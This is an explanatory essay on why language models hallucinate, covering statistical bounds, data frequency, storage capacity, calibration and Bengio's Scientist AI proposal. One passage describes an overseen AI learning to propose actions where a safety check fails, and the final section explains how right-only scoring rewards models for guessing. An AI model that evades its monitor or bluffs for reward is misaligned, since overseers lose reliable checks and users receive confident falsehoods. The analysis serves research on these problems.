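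Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability, a base model's hallucination rate is no lower than the singleton rate minus a term for miscalibration and two usually small corrections. The proof assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely to come up than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without such an assumption, the guarantee weakens as the training text grows and eventually becomes vacuous. Losing the guarantee would not itself stop the hallucinations, but this proof would no longer show that they must occur.

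### From generating statements to judging them

In this first analysis, the model generates statements without a prompt and never abstains. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of OpenAI's 2025 paper, allows for both prompts and abstentions. It also derives the bound in a more general way, by showing that generating valid statements is in a sense harder than telling them from false ones. Statisticians have studied the causes of error in this second task for decades, and the proof applies their findings to language models.

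The proof uses the language model itself as a classifier. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in true text, and half are false statements picked uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and otherwise rejects it. If it misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the items (the subscript stands for "is it valid?"), then the share of false statements among those the model generates is

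$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in true text.

In an invented example, a text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. For the other 200 people, it assigns equal probability to all 365 dates. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the classifier's threshold is 1/364,000.

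| | The 800 people | The 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the statement with the true date | 1/1,000 | 1/365,000 |
| Probability of each statement with a false date | 0 | 1/365,000 |
| Statements the classifier accepts | Only the true one | None |

The classifier rejects every false statement, but it also rejects the true birthdays of the 200 people. These make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 10%. The accepted statements have a total probability of 80% in both the text and the model, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $2 \times 10\% - 1{,}000/364{,}000$, or 19.7%. The model's error rate is slightly higher, at $20\% \times 364/365$, or 19.9%.

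The general proof treats accepted and rejected statements separately. A false statement that the classifier accepts has a weight of $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that weight. If $\delta$ is small, the model generates rejected statements about as often as they occur in true text. It generates each valid one with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so nearly all the remaining probability must go to false statements.

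Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were large, the cross-entropy loss could be lowered by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 100%. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore learn it.

### If 20% of birthdays appear once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that holds for any training algorithm with a probability of at least 99%:

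$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and $\delta = 0$, a base model should give a wrong date at least $20 - 0.5 - 1.5 = 18\%$ of the time. The researchers also describe an algorithm with $\delta = 0$ whose error rate would be at most 20.1% in this case. The answer is therefore about 20%, provided that people ask about each birthday as often as the text mentions it. Users who ask mainly about obscure people would see more errors.

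The algorithm behind the upper figure memorises every birthday in its training data, including the singletons, which appear only once. It makes errors only on people whose birthdays never appear there. The singletons matter only because their number indicates how many birthdays are missing.

Extra passes over the training data add no new facts, so they do not help with facts the data omit. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on this. The training algorithm's output cannot depend on answers missing from its training data, so the missing birthdays can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training finished, and no amount of computation on the existing text could predict them.

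New text helps, but the gains can be very slow. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses a classic result about power laws to study rare tokens. If the $i$-th most common item appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the unseen share falls in proportion to $m^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$, where $m$ is the amount of data. Halving that share takes 4 times as much data if $\alpha$ is 2, 8 times if it is 1.5, and about 2,000 times if it is 1.1. The paper predicts a slower decline for Wikipedia articles and stories than for programming problems.

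Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough either. A model with $\delta = 0$ abstains about as often as the text does, but the writers' uncertainty has little to do with which birthdays the model has not learned, because the writer of an obituary, for example, usually knows the date.

A model can escape the bound by abstaining whenever it lacks the fact. In the example of 1,000 people, a model that replied "I don't know" about the 200 would make no errors. Its $\delta$ would rise to 0.2, because it would give a fifth of its probability to a reply that the text never contains. The phrase "calibrated language models must hallucinate" is easy to misunderstand because "calibrated" here means that a model's statements occur as often as they do in the text. A model that abstained would be uncalibrated in this sense without being overconfident.

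Experiments support the general relationship but not an exact formula. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that how strongly the singleton rate and the error rate are linked varied considerably with the model and the data. The singleton rate is so far a better guide to which kinds of facts models are likely to get wrong than to a particular model's exact error rate.

### Errors that missing facts do not explain

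Most country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the bound permits an error rate of zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles are also mentioned repeatedly, yet invented references were long one of the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be poor models, meaning networks that cannot represent the facts well or have not fitted them well. This fits the finding that the newest models have almost stopped inventing references, which they could not have done if the text had lacked the information.

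Some model designs cause errors that no amount of training can remove. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model cannot reliably choose "her mind" over "his mind", because it uses only the words "out of". If half of such sentences are about women and half are about men, it must be wrong at least half the time.

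In a more recent example from OpenAI, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The task is difficult partly because the model receives tokens instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word first and counts reliably. The researchers assume that the two models had similar training data. If so, the error came from how DeepSeek-V3 worked, and DeepSeek-R1's method removed it.

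### Memorising a fact that appears once per pass

Extra passes can help with facts that the text does contain. To measure how much training this takes, researchers need to know exactly which facts a model has seen, so Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, replaced ordinary text with a database of facts. Each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, the relation "track" and the name of a song. Every entry appeared once per pass.

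The Google DeepMind team trained models with about 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters for up to 200 passes over the data. They then gave each model a subject and relation and had it complete the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if the database did not contain it for that subject and relation.

Larger models and more passes over the training data reduced hallucinations about facts in that data. A model of a given size needed at least 20 passes to get close to its lowest hallucination rate. The largest and longest-trained model still hallucinated about 5% of the time when trained on only 1% of the database, or over 6.5 million facts. Reaching 5% took a model about ten times larger than Hoffmann's law recommends for that amount of data, and so about ten times the compute.

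Always choosing the most probable answer lowered the rate further, to about 1.5%. But many questions, such as who wrote a particular paper, had several correct answers, and the model then gave fewer of them.

Every model, however, hallucinated on at least about half of the facts that the researchers had held back, and long training eventually raised that rate. For a given model size and number of passes through the data, a larger database also raised the hallucination rate on facts the model had seen, because there was more to memorise. More data does not have the same effect when the data are ordinary text, probably because ordinary text repeats many facts and patterns.

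Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to find the remaining hallucinations. The best detectors were copies of the language model with all their parameters adjusted for the task. The researchers scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a detector finds most of the errors with few false alarms. Scores were lowest for the models that hallucinated least, and the researchers concluded that the errors of larger, longer-trained models are harder to detect.

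This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The score depends on how common hallucinations are, although the paper treats it as independent of that. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.5 when half of the answers are wrong and 0.05 when 5% are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 5% of correct ones. If half of the answers are wrong, 94% of its warnings are justified, but if only 5% are wrong, 46% of the same detector's warnings are. At least part of the decline must come from errors becoming rarer. Users of a better model would still face more false alarms for each error found, but the experiment does not establish that its errors look more convincing.

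### How often real text mentions a fact

Real training text states some facts millions of times and others once. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, examined how this affects accuracy. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its main subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. This measure is imperfect, since only 33% of the 300 such documents they read contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

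Accuracy was nevertheless strongly related to the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On another set of questions, people who could consult the source text did best on those with few relevant documents, so difficulty alone does not explain the model's lower accuracy on rare facts.

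To test for cause and effect, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both versions did poorly on questions that had few.

Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but the gains were small. Each tenfold increase in BLOOM's size added roughly the same number of percentage points to its accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their analysis gives more than $10^{18}$ parameters, while their introduction gives $10^{15}$ for competitive accuracy on rare facts. Both figures are far beyond the size of any current model, but the gap between them shows that such a long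 extrapolation is unreliable.

Collecting more web text may not help much, because different collections tend to cover the same things. When five collections were compared by how many relevant documents they had for each question, the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Supplying the right Wikipedia paragraph with the question worked far better, especially for rare facts.

These models date from 2022 or earlier. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey later research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and conclude that failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge have persisted even as scaling improved average performance.

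### How much a model can store

A model might also lack a fact because its parameters have no room for it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity with invented biographies that gave details such as each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They generated the details at random, so they could calculate that each biography contained about 47.6 bits of information, excluding the person's name.

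Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained on biographies, could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for nearly 300 million of the biographies without the names. The researchers estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

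*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter and a calculation that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes. DeepSeek V4 Pro already has more parameters than that, so size is not necessarily the main obstacle. However, developers normally make far fewer than 100 passes over an entire training corpus.

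Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish passes over the data from *exposures*, the number of times a fact appears during training. One pass over a large web collection might include the capital of the United States a million times and a stranger's birthday once. Giving the birthday 1,000 exposures by repeating the whole collection would also repeat everything else 1,000 times, and the data repetition experiments described earlier show that repetition stops helping long before that.

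Rewording the text reduces the number of training passes needed. When another language model had written 40 versions of each biography, 25 passes gave 1,000 exposures, and the trained models stored almost as much per parameter. Varied wording also makes knowledge easier to use. In earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, models that had seen only one version of each biography could memorise it word for word but almost never answered questions about it correctly.

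How many facts a model can store also depends on the other text in its training data. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the start of every useful text, comparable to a website's name, reduced the loss to a factor of two without a larger model or more exposures. By contrast, the choice of architecture made little difference once each fact had 1,000 exposures.

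These experiments used small models and artificial facts, so the exact ratios may not apply to commercial models. But they show that a model can fail to learn a fact that appears in its training text, and that how developers present the text can matter a great deal.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, try to prove that no language model can be free of hallucinations. They treat a model as a computer program that answers every question, and the truth as a function $f$ that assigns each question its only correct answer. A model hallucinates in their sense if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

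The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century. One list contains the models $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$, with each stage of training as a separate entry, and another contains all questions $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. The correct answers are then chosen so that the answer to each $s_i$ differs from the one $h_i$ gives, which makes every model on the list wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each $s_i$ also differs from the answers of all earlier models, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

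The theorem holds for any architecture, any data and any amount of training. But it only shows that, for every model, there is some possible set of facts that the model would get wrong. The proof chooses those facts to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that ordinary facts about the world are arranged this way. The theorem also can't show that current algorithms are worse than their alternatives, because it applies equally to any computer program that might replace them.

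Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that the important quantity is how often people ask the questions a model gets wrong. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. If the first question on a list comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on, then all the questions after the twentieth together make up about one in a million of those asked. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, an algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, even though it still gets infinitely many questions wrong.

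Their algorithm only memorises, much like the multiplication program described earlier, but it returns an empty reply to any question it has not stored. The amount of data it may need grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues do not propose building it. They aim to show that practical failures must come from the data or the algorithm, including the computation it requires, and that the diagonal argument does not explain them.

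Xu and colleagues acknowledge two ways around their theorem. A model that never answers never hallucinates, and the main theorem does not apply to a model that can draw on outside knowledge, such as a database. OpenAI's researchers describe a simple system that combines both approaches and would not hallucinate, though it would be of limited use. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

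Other questions are hard because answering them takes too much computation. Listing every string of $n$ characters from a two-letter alphabet takes $2^n$ lines, which is more than a quadrillion for $n = 50$. No person or program, including a language model, could finish that list in a reasonable time. A model that explains this instead of producing a false list has not made an error.

### What missing facts do to the argument

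If premise 1 requires an adequate algorithm to correctly answer questions about birthdays missing from the training data, no algorithm trained on that data could be adequate. Even a perfect learner could not learn these birthdays from the data, so a model's failure to learn them is not evidence that its algorithm is inadequate.

Models learn facts less reliably when the text states them only a few times. The models in these experiments needed many exposures to store a fact reliably, whereas a database can store a birthday after a single reading. This inefficiency is a real weakness of current training, and it resembles Sutskever's complaint that models need far more data than people. More exposures, reworded text or a search engine can make up for it, though each requires extra resources.

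A finished assistant with either kind of ignorance can still avoid asserting a date. A perfect learner that had never seen a person's birthday would give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. It could abstain or guess with that level of confidence without being overconfident. A model that names a date without any sign of doubt is overconfident as well as ignorant, and adding the missing birthday to its training data would fix its answer to that one question but not its overconfidence. OpenAI concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable for a model of any size, even one that can search and reason. It also concludes that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain.

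## Whether learning to predict text makes a model overconfident

A perfect learner that had never seen someone's birthday would spread its confidence over all 365 dates. Whether a language model does something similar depends on how its training handles questions that the data leave open. Yoshua Bengio argues that the standard training objective handles them badly. If he is right, the algorithm is at fault, and more of the same training may not fix the problem.

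### One explanation or an average of several

Pretraining uses *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the parameters that make the training data most probable. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, object that many explanations often fit the data equally well. These explanations all get the same score, so a learner can put all its confidence in one of them without increasing its loss.

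They illustrate the danger with a system that has to judge whether an action is harmful. It has two equally good explanations of its observations, and only one of them implies harm. Suppose the first gives a probability of harm of 0.99 and the second gives 0.01. A learner that happens to settle on the second will report a risk of 1%. A *Bayesian* learner keeps both explanations and weights them by how well they fit the data and how plausible they were beforehand. This weighting is the *Bayesian posterior*. With equal weights, the learner reports

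$$0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.5.$$

If each explanation is equally likely to be right, we can calculate the cross-entropy loss that each learner should expect on the next case:

| Learner | Reported probability of harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to the harmless explanation | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| Commits to the harmful explanation | 0.99 | 2.31 |
| Averages the two | 0.50 | 0.69 |

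Averaging does far better on the new case, but the training data give no reason to prefer it. If the two explanations made identical predictions on every training example, their average did too, so all three learners have the same training loss. Maximum likelihood therefore allows this kind of overconfidence but doesn't require it. How often it occurs in practice has to be measured.

### Image classifiers that grew overconfident

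Some of the best evidence that learning to predict text makes a model overconfident comes from image classifiers. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network labels nearly all of its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. For example, raising the probability of a correct label from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010. The network makes more mistakes on new images, so the extra confidence is unjustified there.

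Larger networks have more capacity to fit their training images in this way, and in these experiments the expected calibration error (ECE) rose with both depth and width. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for an older five-layer design. Strengthening the penalty on large parameters improved calibration, and continued to do so well past the point where accuracy was best. This pattern fits the explanation Guo and colleagues give for the overconfidence, though they do not claim to have established its cause.

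They also found a remarkably simple correction. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides every score by the same number $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top label gets a probability of 94% if $T$ is 1 and 74% if $T$ is 2. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. The researchers chose $T$ using images kept out of training, and the large network's ECE fell from 16.5 points to 1.3.

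The network's scores evidently contained most of the information needed for good calibration and were just too extreme. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) reports a similar result for simplified classifiers. A Bayesian method had the best calibration, but temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of ordinarily trained classifiers to about 0.1%, which would be low enough for most practical purposes.

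### The probability that minimises the loss

What happened to the image classifiers may seem surprising, because cross-entropy is a *proper scoring rule*. This means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by stating the true probability. Suppose an event has a true probability of $q$ and a model gives it a probability of $p$. The expected loss and its slope are

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

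$$L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $p = q$. If the true probability is 60%, a predicted probability of 60% gives an expected loss of 0.673. Mild overconfidence, at 70%, raises the loss to 0.696, and severe overconfidence, at 99%, raises it to 1.848.

This calculation applies to new cases. But in a fixed training set, each image has a single label, so a network that can memorise the labels gets the lowest loss by giving each one a probability of 100%. Guo and colleagues saw accuracy improve while the loss on test images got worse in a run that made more than 375 passes over the same training images.

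Developers of language models usually watch the loss on text kept out of training and stop before it rises, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Developers of image classifiers care more about the share of correct labels, so they often keep training even while the loss on new images increases. On this account, the same objective can give good or bad calibration depending on when training stops. A developer who ran out of text and repeated it until the loss on new text rose could expect a language model to develop the same calibration problem as image classifiers.

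The calculation also answers part of the Bayesian objection, because a single set of parameters can represent uncertainty about which explanation is right. In Bengio and Hu's example from 2023, a learner has seen only that 2 turns into 4 and does not know whether the rule is doubling or squaring. Suppose the training text contains thousands of such puzzles, and 3 turns into 6 in half of them and into 9 in the other half. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of 50%. Maximum likelihood training therefore leads a model to divide its probability among the possible answers wherever the data contain enough similar cases with different outcomes.

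### How well calibrated base models are

Experiments on language models support this more favourable view. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, which Anthropic had pretrained on 850 billion tokens. On the multiple-choice questions in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the probabilities that the largest model assigned to answers came close to how often those answers were correct. Calibration improved with model size.

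The format of the questions considerably affected the model's calibration. The prompt had to list all the options with letters, so that the model could answer with one letter. Otherwise, the model would divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Calibration improved when the prompt included a few solved examples from the same test, and got markedly worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

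Kadavath and colleagues then had the models write their own answers and estimate the probability that each was correct. This was harder, partly because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. But with solved examples in the prompt, the estimates were well calibrated, and larger models' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. Showing a model several of its other attempts at the same question improved the estimates further.

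Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, measured models' confidence on open-ended questions without asking the models to estimate it. They put each question to a model 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 as the model's confidence. If 35 of the answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

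In more than 650 experiments, the team tested models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters on trivia, difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, and school and competition mathematics. Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Calibration did not improve with capability.

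Kadavath and colleagues measured something different from the Apple team, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Small models may just be worse at matching answers to letters in a multiple-choice test, which would not affect the Apple experiments. The Apple team also used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because most developers don't publish their training compute. Neither team found that base models become more overconfident as they grow.

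### Why predicting tokens can calibrate meanings

Training on individual tokens would not obviously produce accurate confidence in whole answers. In the explanation Nakkiran and colleagues propose, a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them could lower its loss on new text by reducing the probability of every wording of its most probable answer. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

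They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. This one is easy only if the model can predict, before writing its first token, how likely it is to give each answer. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when the answer requires a long calculation. The researchers have not proved every step of this account, so they tested its main prediction. They added a small number of trainable parameters to Qwen2.5 models and trained these to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, which answers the model would give and how often. Models whose answers could be predicted well in this way tended to be better calibrated.

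The theory also identifies two things that can worsen calibration. One is post-training with an objective other than cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The base version and one fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a third, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much worse. Many other post-trained models were also overconfident, and OpenAI found that post-training made GPT-4 less calibrated.

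The other is written reasoning, because a model that works through a problem cannot predict its final answer at the start. When base models reasoned about mathematics, however, they became underconfident. For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at each problem and scatters the rest over many wrong answers, its most common answer is always right, but its confidence is only 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on the harder competition problems.

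These results are strong evidence against the general claim that learning to predict text makes a model overconfident. If even small base models are calibrated on ordinary questions, most of the overconfidence on such questions probably arises after pretraining. This suggests that more pretraining is the wrong remedy for much of the overconfidence in finished assistants.

### Familiar questions and new ones

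Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only questions that resemble the training data. They would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, because that test's questions are about common misconceptions. However, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the model could see lettered options.

Calibration did break down in another of their experiments, which trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia, the models had learned something general about their own abilities, because their predictions still helped to distinguish which arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions they could answer. But the percentages they gave on these new tasks were poorly calibrated.

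*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Most were slightly overconfident on familiar kinds of images and became more overconfident as the images differed more from the training data. Even after temperature scaling, all the models had a higher calibration error on unfamiliar images.

The example of the harmful action shows why such a correction has limits. Suppose the two explanations agree on every familiar case and predict those cases with the right confidence. Then the best temperature on familiar cases is 1, which leaves the reported risk of harm at 1%. The familiar cases contain no evidence that the correct risk estimate for the new case is 50%.

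Good average calibration can hide overconfidence on new questions. Suppose a model states 99% confidence in each of 1,000 answers. It is right 99% of the time on 980 familiar questions, but only half the time on 20 new ones, where two explanations disagree. Its overall accuracy is 98%, so its confidence is only about one percentage point too high on average, but it is 49 points too high on the new questions.

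Bengio's charge therefore still applies, but to a narrower range of questions. Maximum likelihood training favors matching a model's confidence to its accuracy on the kinds of questions that its data cover. It does much less to prevent overconfidence where equally good explanations imply different answers and the data contain few similar cases. None of these experiments tests such questions separately, so they do not show how often language models are overconfident on them.

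### The proposed remedy

Bengio is the scientific director of LawZero, which is developing an alternative called *Scientist AI*. The 2025 design keeps the separate world model and inference machine that he and Hu had proposed, with the world model generating theories that could explain the data. Bengio and colleagues want the world model to give each theory a weight according to the Bayesian posterior,

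$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory}) \times 2^{-\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. The first factor favours theories that fit the data. The second is the *prior*, or plausibility before seeing the data, and favours short theories. The inference machine then averages over the theories:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{theory})\, P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}).$$

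No computer could list every possible theory, so neural networks have to approximate both steps. During training, a network proposes theories rather than imitating examples as in ordinary pretraining. The algorithm compares how often the network proposes each theory with that theory's score, the product of the two factors above. The objective reaches its minimum only when the network proposes theories exactly in proportion to their scores, so a network that always picked one of two equally good theories would not reach it.

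Bengio and colleagues claim that computation, not data, limits how far this training can go, because the world model can supply endless practice questions. They argue that more compute reliably improves the answers and that, in the limit, the probabilities converge to the correct ones.

"Correct" here means correct given the evidence. More compute helps the system use its evidence better, but it would not reveal a birthday that is missing from the data.

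Even so, the Scientist AI design would have an advantage over maximum likelihood when data are scarce. In ordinary pretraining, repeating the same text eventually makes the model worse. Under the Scientist AI design, training indefinitely on the same data should bring the network closer to a well-defined answer that includes the right amount of doubt.

### What the 2026 theory guarantees

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats the proposal more formally. Its system has a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer, which generates possible explanations for the Predictor to evaluate.

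The training data also differ in that most sentences are labeled as claims that a person made, while proofs, measurements and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of someone who says that the Earth is flat. The system must estimate the probability that the Earth is flat as part of explaining why the person said so. Even if many people repeat the claim, the system may rate a group with false beliefs as a better explanation than a flat Earth.

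Write $P_n$ for the Bayesian posterior after $n$ observations and $Q$ for the Predictor. The paper requires a training objective $J$ with

$$J(P_n) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(Q) > 0 \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n.$$

It then defines a form of overconfidence. With the tolerance set at 10%, the Predictor is overconfident in this sense on a query if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The researchers prove that the share of such queries tends to zero as training continues.

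The proof is short because the researchers assume its hardest step, that gaps of more than five percentage points between the Predictor and the posterior disappear on all but a vanishing share of queries as training continues. Every failure involves such a gap, so the failures must disappear as well. The result does not show that any actual training run would converge, or how much compute it would need. The paper also acknowledges that the error rate need not fall steadily during training, so the result is weaker than the earlier claim that more compute always helps.

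Bengio and colleagues concede that after any finite amount of training, there may be rare queries on which the Predictor is overconfident. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments test it under new conditions. The original charge concerns a very similar situation, in which explanations make the same predictions for everything observed so far but different ones for a new case.

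Rare failures may also matter more than their frequency suggests. If the system checks the actions of another AI, that AI may learn to propose exactly the actions on which the check fails. Bengio raised this problem in the interview, and it is one reason he wants the system to reject questions it can't answer reliably. This could help considerably, but a network with finite training would probably also have to judge which questions the system can answer reliably.

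The guarantee for the Scientist AI objective has the same general form as the defence of cross-entropy. Both objectives have the right probabilities as their unique best solution, and both allow errors before training reaches it. Cross-entropy needs ever more data to reach that solution, while the Scientist AI objective needs ever more computation on the data available. Either algorithm could be adequate in the limit but inadequate with any practical amount of data or computation.

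### Objections to the Bayesian alternative

The most immediate objection is that no one has shown the method works at scale. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried these techniques only on specialised problems, where the theories were short enough for networks far smaller than leading AI models to generate. Systems with a separate world model have done very well in games, where the rules are known, but less well where they have to learn the rules. The 2026 paper lists requirements for labelling the data but does not provide a finished algorithm. Current language models have faults, but researchers can measure their calibration.

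The choice of prior is a more fundamental difficulty. The length of a theory depends on the language used to write it, and Bengio and colleagues say that how to choose this language is an open question. In the example of the harmful action, both explanations had the same length. If the harmful one were three bits longer, its prior weight would be one eighth of the other's, and the reported risk would fall from 50% to 12%. In a language that made it three bits shorter, the risk would be 88%. More data usually reduce the prior's influence, but here the data favour neither explanation, so the prior alone determines the answer.

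Experiments also suggest that approximate Bayesian methods can lose the uncertainty they are meant to preserve. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) studies *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of evidence rather than from chance. One way to estimate it is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Fellaji and Pennerath measure this disagreement as the entropy, or unpredictability, of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

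If two networks assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to harm, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.92 bits. If both networks assigned 0.5, the average would be the same, but the epistemic uncertainty would be zero because the predictions would match and all the uncertainty would be attributed to chance.

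In theory, larger networks should show more epistemic uncertainty, because they can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath tested this on small images of handwritten digits and of everyday objects. They used groups of ten networks, and single networks run 30 times with different parts switched off at random each time. On the digits, uncertainty fell as networks grew. On the more varied images of objects, it collapsed for large networks trained on few images, where it should in theory have been highest.

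The larger networks were generally more accurate, so measuring accuracy did not reveal the problem. But in large networks trained on few images, epistemic uncertainty was worse than random guessing at telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. It worked well in large networks trained on many images, and those conditions are closer to a language model's.

These experiments do not refute Scientist AI, because they used small networks and rough approximations of a posterior over network parameters, whereas Bengio and colleagues propose a single network that generates a range of theories. Their objective also directly penalises the network for giving too little weight to a good theory, as long as that theory comes up during training.

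That proviso is serious. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where there is no guarantee of finding them all without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system every theory scientists have already proposed, which would help with known alternatives but not with those no one has thought of. If training never found the harmful explanation in the example, the average would contain only the harmless one, and the system would report a risk of 1%, just like the learner that had committed to the harmless explanation from the start.

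## How rewards for correct answers teach models to guess

If much of the overconfidence in finished assistants comes from post-training, the way developers score answers is a likely cause. Most tests, and many of the rewards in reinforcement learning, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so a model that answers "I don't know" scores no better than one that makes something up.

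### When a guess pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability $p$ of being right. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, the expected score is $p$ for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a birthday picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this rule, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

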